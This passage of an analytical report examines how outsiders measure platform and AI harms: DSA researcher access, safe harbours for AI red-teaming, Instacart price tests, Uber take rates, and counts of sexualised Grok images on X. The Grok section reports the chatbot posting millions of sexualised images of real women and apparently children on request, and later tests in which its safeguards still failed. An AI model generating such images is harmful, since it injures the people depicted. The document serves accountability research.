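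Chatbots were outside these rules until 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It was the first chatbot included, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The company has until January 2027 to comply (Slaughter and May, 2026). Chatbots built into a designated service, such as Grok on X, may come under that service's obligations. Separate chatbots that the Commission has not designated have no obligations under Article 40.

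The simpler route will probably yield little about ChatGPT, because conversations with it are private. To measure how often it misinforms people about voting, for example, researchers will need vetted access to samples or totals drawn from those conversations. OpenAI will have a stronger privacy objection than Facebook had over political adverts, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages. The search-engine label could also cause disputes, since people use ChatGPT for other things, such as writing letters or company.

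Enforcement has so far concerned public data. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. One of the three violations was that X obstructed researchers, both through its application process and through terms that forbade them to scrape public posts. The maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. X is challenging the decision in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has said it will join the challenge. X nevertheless submitted a plan to comply. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted the plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out. The plan's effect on researchers is therefore not yet known.

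In October 2025 the Commission had also reached the preliminary view that Meta, Facebook's parent company, and TikTok made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. It separately accused Meta of making illegal content difficult to report. Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) covers action on reporting tools in December 2026. Peers points out that the case law has not yet established whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court themselves, so researchers who are denied access largely depend on the Commission and national regulators.

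### Protection for people who test AI systems

The DSA does not protect someone who simply opens an account with a chatbot and tests it. Such tests often look like misuse. To check whether a chatbot will encourage self-harm, a tester has to write messages that may get the account suspended. Counting false answers requires only ordinary questions, but thousands of them, and OpenAI's terms forbid users to extract its output automatically. Testers can pay to send questions through OpenAI's interface for software developers, but the answers may differ from those in the consumer app, which adds its own instructions and may remember earlier conversations.

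*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for people who test AI systems in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Companies might fear that anyone they caught misusing a model would claim to be a researcher, so the proposal would let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. It would also require companies to explain suspensions and hear appeals. More than 350 researchers, journalists and others signed an open letter in support.

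A promise not to sue does not ensure that anyone fixes the problem. Longpre and colleagues therefore also proposed, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a standard form for reporting flaws and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company whose system might share the flaw. Both ideas come from computer security, where companies have long invited outsiders to report weaknesses and often paid them.

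American law has not gone as far. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on AI bias and other harmful outputs from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacles were terms of service and account suspensions, which the exemption would not remove. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first introduced in the Senate in December 2022, would have protected some researchers who collect data from social media, but Congress has not passed it.

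AI companies have mostly agreed to protect security research, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta have all promised some form of safe harbour to people who report security flaws. But when OpenAI began paying for such reports in 2023, it excluded problems with the content of its models' outputs, which left out false answers and most other diffuse harms.

The broadest promise is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, and not to sue them or retaliate by technical means for testing the models and publishing the results. The evaluators must not misuse personal data, disrupt the service or endanger public safety. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which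 normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, and Meta refused.

The code was written for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a model. Of the dangers it covers, only large-scale manipulation is close to a diffuse harm. Companies also set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so a newspaper that wants to count a chatbot's mistakes about pensions cannot assume that the promise covers it.

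## Coordinated tests of algorithmic prices and pay

Outsiders can test prices more easily than recommendations or chatbot conversations, because any customer with an account can see them. In September 2025, volunteers compared the prices that Instacart showed them at the same moment. Instacart ended the price differences within two weeks after the results appeared. Several American states have since restricted algorithmic pricing, although the new laws would probably not have forbidden the differences the volunteers found. Uber drivers have similarly pooled their trip records to find out how much of each fare the company keeps.

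### Five shopping sessions

Three organisations ran the Instacart test: Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank that also campaigns; Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products; and More Perfect Union, a nonprofit news organisation. They held one session for each of five stores, two Targets and three Safeways, in Minnesota, Ohio, Seattle and Washington, D.C. Volunteers joined four of the sessions by video call and met in a conference room for the other. The organisers helped everyone add the same 18 to 20 items, such as a dozen eggs and a jar of peanut butter, to their Instacart carts. The volunteers then took screenshots of the prices but bought nothing.

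The researchers received data from 437 people but could use only 193 of the submissions. Many of the others lacked a screenshot, or showed the wrong size of box or the wrong store. Excluding these submissions probably did little to distort the results, since a volunteer who picks the wrong box of Cheerios is no more likely than anyone else to see a high price. But the test was smaller than some accounts suggest, including a later Consumer Reports press release that refers to nearly 400 shoppers.

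Volunteers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the volunteer. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The basket total varied by about 7%.

At the Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Mistakes by the volunteers could not have produced this pattern, and price changes during the session would not have either. Instacart had also advertised the practice. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software runs price experiments, and its website told retailers that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." The researchers could therefore easily attribute the differences to price testing on Instacart.

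In a November follow-up, 88 other volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. Groundwork Collaborative left these results out of its main figures. They show that the practice extended beyond the first two chains, but two products are too few to show how common it was at each retailer.

### What the $1,200 estimate means

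The study's most widely repeated estimate is that the price differences could cost a family $1,200 a year. Instacart estimates that groceries cost $363 per person per month, which comes to $17,424 a year for a household of four adults. Seven per cent of that is $1,220, which Groundwork Collaborative rounds to $1,200.

The basket totals printed in its report give a slightly smaller gap:

| Store | Cheapest basket | Dearest basket | Gap |
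|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The average of these gaps is 6.3%, which would come to about $1,100 a year. The report may omit some totals, since it says each store had at least four price groups but lists only three totals for three of the stores.

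A more serious problem is that the $1,200 is the gap between the cheapest basket and the most expensive. A household would lose that much only if it bought all its groceries through Instacart and always saw the highest total. In North Canton, about 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart, and only 13% saw the highest. The average shopper there would have paid about 2% more than the cheapest total, or roughly $340 a year on the same spending.

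Even the $340 may not be a loss, because nobody outside the company knows what shoppers would have paid without the experiment. For example, a box of Wheat Thins at the Seattle Safeway cost $4.89 for 62% of shoppers, $4.69 for 22%, $4.31 for 8% and $3.99 for 8%, an average of about $4.73. The experiment cost the average buyer 74 cents if the ordinary price was $3.99, but saved them 16 cents if it was $4.89.

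Groundwork Collaborative accurately calls the $1,200 a "cost swing" in its summary. Elsewhere in the report, it says that a household exposed to the average fluctuation will spend "roughly an extra $1,200", which does not follow from the data. The study showed convincingly that shoppers saw unequal prices, but not that they lost money overall.

Shoppers might still lose money after an experiment ends. Instacart advertised that Eversight's software could raise a store's sales by 1% to 3% and the extra profit on each additional sale by 2% to 5%. If an experiment shows that shoppers will pay $4.89 for crackers, the retailer can then charge everyone $4.89, and volunteers comparing their screens would find no difference.

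### Instacart's defence

Instacart said that it assigned customers to prices at random, by product category and location, and used no personal or demographic data. The researchers' analysis is consistent with this, as they found only small price differences by shoppers' age, race, gender, income and frequency of Instacart use, which chance could explain. But 193 people across five stores are too few to reveal a subtle pattern, and the researchers had not collected shopping histories at the Safeway stores. The results therefore do not rule out some use of personal data, though they provide no evidence of it.

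The company also called the tests limited and short-term, and said that only 10 retailers took part, all of which already charged more on Instacart than in their shops. It said most customers saw the "standard" price, and some saw slightly higher or lower ones. The Wheat Thins prices could fit this description, but outsiders cannot check which price was standard. Instacart compared the tests to those that retailers have long run in physical stores, but two people at the same shelf normally see the same price.

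Instacart's claim that retailers set and control their own prices did not hold for Target. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not tell the company what to charge. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added an amount to cover its own costs. Instacart itself had been testing how large that amount should be at the two Target stores, and said those tests had ended.

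Critics could also object to the choice of volunteers. Many were members of Consumer Reports or More Perfect Union, and the organisers wanted new rules on pricing. Groundwork Collaborative concedes that the participants were not representative of the American population and were unusually comfortable with technology. This weakens the percentages more than the finding that the practice existed. The 74% figure is for a basket the researchers chose, and the gap between the highest and lowest price tends to grow as more people check.

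### The end of the price tests

The organisations published their results on 9 December 2025. The same day Senator Ruben Gallego announced a bill to ban prices based on personal data, and within two weeks at least 12 members of Congress had written to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). On 17 December Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation in response to the study, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. The FTC would not confirm this but said it was "disturbed" by what it had read in the press. The next day it settled an unrelated case with Instacart, over delivery fees and subscriptions, for $60 million.

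On 22 December Instacart announced that it was ending the tests immediately, saying that charging different prices for the same item at the same store had "missed the mark for some customers". The timing and the company's explanation make this a clear case of measurement changing a company's behaviour, although the reported investigation probably added pressure.

Instacart told Consumer Reports that retailers and brands could still test promotions and discounts on its customers after the change. The volunteers had found signs of such tests. All the volunteers at one Washington Safeway saw ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29 for some and as much as $5.59 for others. Instacart had also said brands might use data on customers' behaviour to decide which discounts to offer.

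In January, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked Instacart for its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. Since November 2025, state law had required companies to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price. James said Instacart had buried its disclosures behind fine print. California's attorney general also opened an investigation.

### Laws against surveillance pricing

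The new state laws target surveillance pricing, which means using a person's data to set the price they are charged. A company might charge someone more because of their income or because they live far from a competing shop. Legislators were working on this before anyone tested Instacart. Groundwork Collaborative's own report lists 2025 bills in California, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois and Pennsylvania, as well as one in Congress. In 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies to provide information on the practice, though the Trump administration later shelved that inquiry.

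Maryland was the first state to pass a ban on surveillance pricing of groceries. As introduced on 4 February 2026, the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) would have stopped food retailers from varying prices within a business day "based on demand or other factors". That wording arguably covered random price tests. But the bill applied only to businesses with premises of at least 15,000 square feet, so it might have covered Safeway but not Instacart.

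Legislators extended the bill to delivery services but narrowed the ban. The Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026), as enacted in April, forbids using personal data to charge a customer a higher price for most groceries. It has nine exemptions, including loyalty programmes, subscriptions and prices for customers who agree to provide their data. Retailers' associations negotiated these with the governor's office and legislators. The state must give a company 45 days to correct a violation before taking action, and customers cannot sue.

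Connecticut followed Maryland. New Jersey's governor signed a third law on 23 July, after votes of 22 to 14 in the Senate and 51 to 20 in the Assembly, according to PYMNTS's *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (2026). From August 2027, the New Jersey Legislature's *Fair Price Protection Act* (2026) forbids raising or lowering grocery prices on the basis of personal data. It allows discounts if the seller publishes the conditions and applies them uniformly, and it has a separate exception for loyalty programmes. Customers can sue companies themselves, according to Consumer Reports' *New Jersey becomes third state to curb personalized pricing* (2026).

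On 4 June, New York's legislature passed a broader bill, covering most businesses. It would ban companies from using personal data to set individual prices and require them to disclose automated pricing that does not use such data, according to PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2026 to act on it, and the law firm Clark Hill (2026) expected the text to change if she signed. On 22 September, Seattle's council passed a ban on surveillance pricing for groceries and other essentials and sent it to the mayor to sign, according to Consumer Reports' *Seattle City Council votes to ban surveillance pricing in sale of groceries*.

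If Instacart really assigned prices at random, none of these measures would clearly have stopped it:

| Measure | What it forbids | Would it have forbidden the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland bill as introduced | Varying prices within a business day | Arguably, for large shops but not for Instacart |
| Maryland law | Using personal data to charge more for food | No |
| New Jersey law | Using personal data to vary grocery prices | No |
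| New York State bill | Using personal data to set individual prices | Apparently not, but Instacart might have had to disclose them |
| Seattle bill | Using personal data to change the price of essentials | Apparently not |

The answers would change if investigators found that Instacart had used personal data after all. A court might also have to decide whether software uses personal data when it stores an account's price group. New Jersey's law could affect the discounts Instacart still allows, since a secret discount based on a shopper's behaviour does not meet the law's conditions.

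Politicians have often described the problem more broadly than their laws do. When Governor Wes Moore signed Maryland's law, he said that people deserved a price "not different from the customer who walked in just before them", but the law does not guarantee that. WAMC reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026) that Andrea Stewart-Cousins, the leader of New York's Senate, objected to giving "different prices to different people based on — what? We're not sure". This is a fair description of what the volunteers found, but the bill bans only prices based on personal data.

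### Whether the test led to the laws

The evidence for the study's influence is strongest in Maryland. Consumer Reports' *Maryland Passes First Law in U.S. Banning Personalized Pricing in Grocery Stores* states that Moore championed the law after the investigation. His administration introduced its bill eight weeks after the results appeared, and he told legislators that delivery apps as well as shops were manipulating prices. Nobody had introduced a similar bill in Maryland in the previous three years, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026).

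However, the background section of that note cites the FTC's study of surveillance pricing and does not mention Instacart. Moore could also have borrowed the idea from other states. The Instacart results probably helped persuade him to act when he did, but a policy was already available to him, and it addressed a different practice from the one tested at Instacart.

There is less evidence that the Instacart test influenced legislation elsewhere. New Jersey's announcement of its law quotes more than a dozen politicians and campaigners, none of whom mentions the test. In Seattle, Consumer Reports gave the mayor's office technical advice while the office developed the bill, so the organisation clearly had some influence there, but this may have come from its lobbying and expertise as much as from the test.

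Consumer Reports declined to endorse Maryland's law and predicted that it "won't protect Marylanders from surveillance pricing". One reason is that the law forbids only higher prices without defining a normal price, so a shop can raise its list price and offer most customers a discount. The lack of a normal price also made the $1,200 hard to interpret, since nobody can say who has paid too much.

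Consumer Reports has since tested Uber and Lyft, the two largest American ride-hailing companies, and reported that they routinely charged customers significantly different prices for the same trip. It counted trips as the same if the start and destination matched and the app had priced them within minutes, often seconds, of each other. Fares can change with demand in that time, so demand may explain some of the differences, which would be less likely for a jar of peanut butter.

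### What Uber keeps from a Colorado fare

Ride-hailing drivers can see what they earn but often not what the passenger paid, so they cannot work out the company's "take rate", the share of the fare it keeps. In 2023 a Colorado drivers' union failed to get a pay transparency bill passed. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists because the lobbyists could cite internal data, while the union had only anecdotes and screenshots.

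The union then worked with university researchers on a data donation tool, which *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes. The researchers first suggested putting a code in each car that passengers could scan to report their fare. Drivers rejected this because they could lose their Uber account if a passenger complained. Instead, drivers logged in through Argyle, a company that retrieves gig workers' payroll records with their permission. Uber's records contained both the driver's pay and the passenger's price. Two of the researchers checked several of these records by taking Uber rides together, one as the driver and the other as the passenger. Lyft's records did not include passenger prices, so the study left Lyft out.

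Over 18 months 45 drivers donated records of 76,625 trips, some of them dating back to 2017. For each trip the researchers calculated

take rate = platform fees ÷ (passenger's price − tips) × 100

Uber's take rate averaged 30% across all the trips, which is equivalent to charging the driver $7.50 in fees when a passenger pays $25 without a tip. The researchers left out drivers' bonuses and trips on which Uber lost money, for instance because the passenger had a discount. Both choices probably make Uber's share look larger than it was.

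Even so, the result was lower than the union had expected. Drivers who answered a survey guessed that Uber took 55% of their fares, and thought 21% would be fair. It actually took 33%. The most common take rate was about 39% at times of high demand, when Uber raises its prices, and 27% at other times. More Perfect Union had already publicised preliminary figures of 53% and 46% on an undated page. A campaign that relies on early results may have to correct them later.

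Extreme cases were more useful for lobbying than the average. Uber had kept 80% or more of the fare on a few trips, and organisers felt that these cases supported what drivers had said. Calacci and colleagues observe that averages obscure such cases, and that organisers looked for other data when the results did not support their arguments. Even so, union negotiators told the researchers that the figures helped them feel better prepared for meetings with the companies.

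Colorado's governor signed a transparency law on 5 June 2024. Since February 2025, ride-hailing companies have had to show what the passenger paid and what the driver received on a single screen after each trip, so drivers can work out the take rate themselves. The law does not limit the take rate or set minimum pay. It requires companies to provide the information that the union had struggled to collect, but leaves drivers to use it.

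It is unclear how much FairFare contributed to the law. According to the abstract of the 2025 preprint, organisers believed the tool had helped influence the bill's language and passage. Later in the preprint, the researchers concede that they cannot trace any specific phrase to their data and that data played only a small role in the campaign. The abstract of the published version, *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2026), claims only that the tool "helped influence state-level advocacy".

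The weaker claim fits the evidence better. That evidence comes from a 45-minute interview with two union officials, who had an interest in continuing to work with the researchers. One of the researchers was also a part-time organiser for the union. The timing is at least plausible, since the union received its first FairFare report in October 2023, before the 2024 legislative session. By December 2025, FairFare had grown to hold records of four million trips from more than 1,000 accounts, according to *New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency* (Schwarz, 2025).

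### Uber drivers' records in Britain

British drivers can get their records from Uber without a company like Argyle, because data protection law entitles them to a copy. The campaign group Worker Info Exchange requested these records on behalf of 258 drivers, and researchers at Oxford analysed them. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compares the drivers' pay before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing", which began in London in February 2023. Uber had previously kept a fixed 25% of each fare. Under the new system, its algorithm sets the fare and the driver's pay separately.

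The fall in hourly pay depends on which hours count as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. By that definition, average pay fell 3% after inflation, from £37.01 an hour in the year before the change to £35.91 in the year after. A British employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a trip, and on that basis pay fell 14%, from £22.20 to £19.06. All these figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs. The larger fall reflects longer waits, and in most months since 2023 drivers have spent more time waiting than carrying passengers.

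Averages across all drivers can also shift because different people are driving. Binns and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 114 drivers who worked throughout the two years. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

Uber's mean take rate stayed at 25%, consistent with its claim that the rate was stable, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber also began keeping a larger share of expensive fares and a smaller share of cheap ones. For example, if it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its mean take rate is still 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 passengers paid, or 34%.

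Binns and colleagues estimate that the amount Uber kept for each hour a driver was on a trip rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70. This comparison is weaker than the ones for pay because the records Uber supplied did not show passengers' fares between February 2022 and February 2023. The earlier figure therefore comes from 2020 to early 2022, when the pandemic had disrupted travel. The missing fares also show a limit of data donation through legal requests, since the company still decides how it records each trip.

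The study shows that pay and waiting times got worse after the change, but not that dynamic pricing was the cause. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many more people, which could also have lengthened waits and lowered pay. Drivers in other parts of Britain, where Uber introduced the system by the summer of 2023, might have served briefly as a comparison group, but most of the volunteers worked in London and Uber did not announce when it made the change elsewhere. The 258 volunteers were also a small, self-selected part of a workforce of about 100,000, and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to join. The evidence linking dynamic pricing to the new pattern of take rates is much stronger, because the previous system fixed Uber's share.

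Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing British drivers its average take rate for each week, though not for each trip. Drivers and journalists had been complaining about hidden fares for some time before that. The Oxford study cannot have prompted the change because it appeared in June 2025. Worker Info Exchange has used the study's findings to ask city governments to make ride-hailing companies publish data on pay and working conditions.

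## Counting harmful or false outputs of AI systems

To count harmful pictures or false answers, somebody first has to decide what qualifies, whereas prices and pay are already numbers that volunteers with the records can compare directly. Researchers usually obtain a sample of a system's outputs, define the harm, have people or software sort the sample, check the sorting, and multiply the share found to be harmful or false by the total number of outputs. A mistake at any step affects the final estimate.

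Three groups used parts of this method in January 2026 on sexualised images that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted on X. Users there could reply to anyone's photograph and ask Grok's public account for an altered version, which Grok then posted publicly. In late December many users began asking Grok to undress women and children or put them in bikinis, and requests surged after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok then posted over 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

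A woman or child whose photograph a stranger sexualises in public suffers a serious individual injury, so for the people in these pictures the harm was not diffuse. One such image is reason enough to act, even without statistics. The counts showed the scale of the harm, which no victim could have known from their own case.

### Three samples and three definitions

Because the images were public, outsiders could collect them without xAI's help. AI Forensics, a European group that investigates algorithms, published the first large count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It covered 20,000 images that Grok had posted between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering by content. A small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, classified each image by whether it showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether the person was in "minimal attire" such as underwear or a bikini.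 It classified 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, and 81% of these showed women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) estimated that Grok posted 4.6 million images in a period starting on 29 December, and drew a random sample of 20,000 of them. Conger and colleagues give 8 January as the last day of the sample, while Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives 9 January. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) as sexualised.

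The *Times* classified far more images, 525,000 from the first week of January. One AI model picked out the images with women in them, another judged whether these were sexual, and people checked a selection. To scale up the result, the newspaper took the total number of images from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X.

| | AI Forensics | CCDH | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates sampled | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | 1 to 7 January |
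| Images classified | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised men, women or children | Sexualised women |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million |

The two totals differ by 1.2 million images, mostly because the groups used different definitions and their software applied them with different degrees of caution. The *Times* left out men and described its own estimate as conservative. Applying CCDH's 65% to the *Times*'s total of 4.4 million gives about 2.9 million, so the different dates explain only about a tenth of the gap.

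The counts agree much more closely for women alone. Women in minimal attire made up about 43% of AI Forensics' sample (81% of 53%), close to the *Times*'s 41%. CCDH found almost two million images of women, according to *The Independent*, or around 40% of its total. The agreement is reassuring because the groups worked separately and used different samples. But all three relied on AI models for most of the sorting, and those models could share the same faults.

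AI Forensics sensibly did not estimate a total. Most of its sample dates from before Musk's post, so its 53% mostly describes how people used Grok before the surge, and Bouchaud says the collection was not exhaustive. A sample's percentage can be safely applied to the total only if every image in the total had the same chance of entering the sample. CCDH's random sample came closest to meeting that condition, provided the collection of 4.6 million images it was drawn from was complete.

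Conger and colleagues compared the totals with those of Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. The comparison gives some sense of how unusual Grok's output was, although videos and images are different units, and many of Grok's images showed people in swimwear.

### What an image does not reveal

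None of the three definitions covers consent. CCDH's total counts an image an adult requests of himself in swimming trunks the same as one in which a user has the AI undress a stranger. Reviewers often cannot tell the two cases apart from the image alone.

Indirect evidence suggests that many of the people shown had not consented. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, Bouchaud found that 95% were replies to other posts, and that in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Common words in the requests for images included "her", "remove" and "bikini". However, the 97.5% covers every kind of request, including questions, and someone replying to another user's post may be asking about a photograph of a celebrity or a drawing. The figure makes it likely that a large share of the sexualised images were non-consensual, but it is not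 enough to estimate that share.

Later accounts often dropped the distinction. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public database of AI incidents, describes all three million images as non-consensual. Most of them may be, but CCDH did not measure how many were.

The counts also did not show how many people were depicted, because the same woman might appear in one image or in fifty. Three million images could mean a few hundred thousand victims or many more. AI Forensics knew that about 8,500 users had requested its 20,000 images, but nobody published a comparable number for the people in them.

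Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, avoided this problem by starting from a list of people. They searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures or similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that 50 members, including one in six of the women, were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Although the denominator is exact, this definition is broad. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. The definition also covers pages that link to an undressing app next to a politician's biography or portrait, and search results whose content may have been deleted or may never have existed. The figure of 50 is therefore misleading as a count of members who have had such images made of them, and eight may be too low because a search by name misses images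 posted without one.

### The 101 images of children

CCDH found 101 sexualised images in its sample that seemed to show children. Each sampled image stood for about 231 images on X, so CCDH estimated that there were 23,338 in all, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

estimated total = (101 ÷ 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

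A different random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For a rare category, the standard error is roughly the square root of the count, here about 10, so the 95% range is about 81 to 121 images in the sample. Multiplying by 231 gives roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images overall. For all sexualised images, the same kind of calculation gives three million, plus or minus only about 30,000.

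These ranges assume that the images were classified correctly. In a rare category, a small error rate can matter more than chance variation in the sample. Suppose that software wrongly labels two in every thousand images as sexualised images of children, which would produce about 40 false alarms in a sample of 20,000. If 40 of the 101 cases were false alarms, the true total would be about 14,000. If there were no false alarms but the software missed three in ten real cases, the total would be about 33,000. An error rate of two in a thousand would hardly change the estimate of three million.

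People can remove false alarms by checking every flagged image, but this does not find the cases the software missed. It also cannot settle how old someone is, because no method can reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in a picture, especially one that an AI system has altered.

AI Forensics' results show how much these choices affect the count. Its software classified 2% of the images, about 400, as showing people who looked 18 or younger, a group that includes some adults and many people who were fully dressed. Bouchaud examined these images by hand and identified 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of CCDH's 0.5%. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 6,900 like these. The dates and definitions differ from CCDH's, and AI Forensics' sample was not random, so this is not a better estimate. But the two results differ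 by much more than sampling error in either could explain.

CCDH's estimate has since been reported as more certain than it was. CCDH estimated the number of sexualised images showing "likely children", and 23,338 was the middle of its range. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) stated that Grok had generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The true number may be below 23,000, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even the lowest of these estimates would mean thousands of images of children in less than two weeks.

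### What came before and after the counts

X, which had earlier sued CCDH over its counts of hate speech, did not comment on the group's figures when they appeared. xAI replied to the news agency AFP with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies", according to SpaceDaily. By then the company had restricted Grok twice. The dates below come mainly from a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

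| Date (2026) | Count published | Company or official action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | | French authorities open an investigation |
| 5 January | AI Forensics: 53% of 20,000 images | |
| 8 January | | European Commission extends an order for X to keep its records on Grok |
| 8 or 9 January | | X limits image generation to paying users |
| 12 January | | Britain's regulator, Ofcom, opens an investigation; Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok |
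| 14 January | | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
| 14 or 15 January | | X announces a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 20 January | AI Forensics: below 10% | |
| 22 January | CCDH: 3.0 million; *New York Times*: 1.8 million | |
| 26 January | | European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| February | | Irish and British data protection regulators open investigations |

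The estimates in the millions therefore cannot have caused X's restrictions or the first investigations. AI Forensics' first count appeared a few days before X put the feature behind a paywall, and it may have added to the pressure. But by then victims were complaining in public and the French authorities had acted. Anyone could see the images, so regulators did not have to wait for a measurement to discover the problem, whereas they did with Instacart's prices.

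The Commission opened its formal investigation four days after the large estimates were published. The estimates may have strengthened its case, but it had already been preserving evidence for more than two weeks. CCDH and the *Times* probably did more to shape how the public remembers the size of the episode than to start the official response.

### Measuring again after the restrictions

AI Forensics looked again at Grok's images from 13 and 14 January and found that fewer than 10% showed people in minimal attire, down from about half. This count was perhaps the most useful of those from January, because a constant bias in the classifier could not explain a fall this large.

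It is harder to say which restriction worked. The images date from the day X announced its ban on revealing clothing, or earlier. Limiting the feature to paying users would by itself reduce the number of images, but it would reduce the share only if those users made proportionally fewer requests of this kind. Verified users produced 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards, so the two samples also came from different groups of people. AI Forensics inferred that X had added some safeguards, which seems likely, but it did not publish the size of the second sample.

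The definition may also have missed some of the images users switched to requesting. Conger and colleagues found that after the second restriction, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

The restrictions did not apply to Grok's own website and app, where the pictures were more explicit. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported suspected images of minors to the French authorities. Outsiders could count every image Grok posted on X but not those it made on the private service, so the 2,000 conversations are weak evidence of how common such images were there or whether users had moved there from X.

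Later tests also found gaps in the safeguards. *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images of people after users said the subjects had not consented. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK) reports that sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still available on xAI's service months after the company's promise. Tests like these show that the safeguards can fail, but they don't measure how often.

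### The investigations in late 2026

Almost a year later, none of the main European investigations had produced a published finding on the images. The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, as the DSA requires. This includes whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching the feature, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The case was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. One of them had classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

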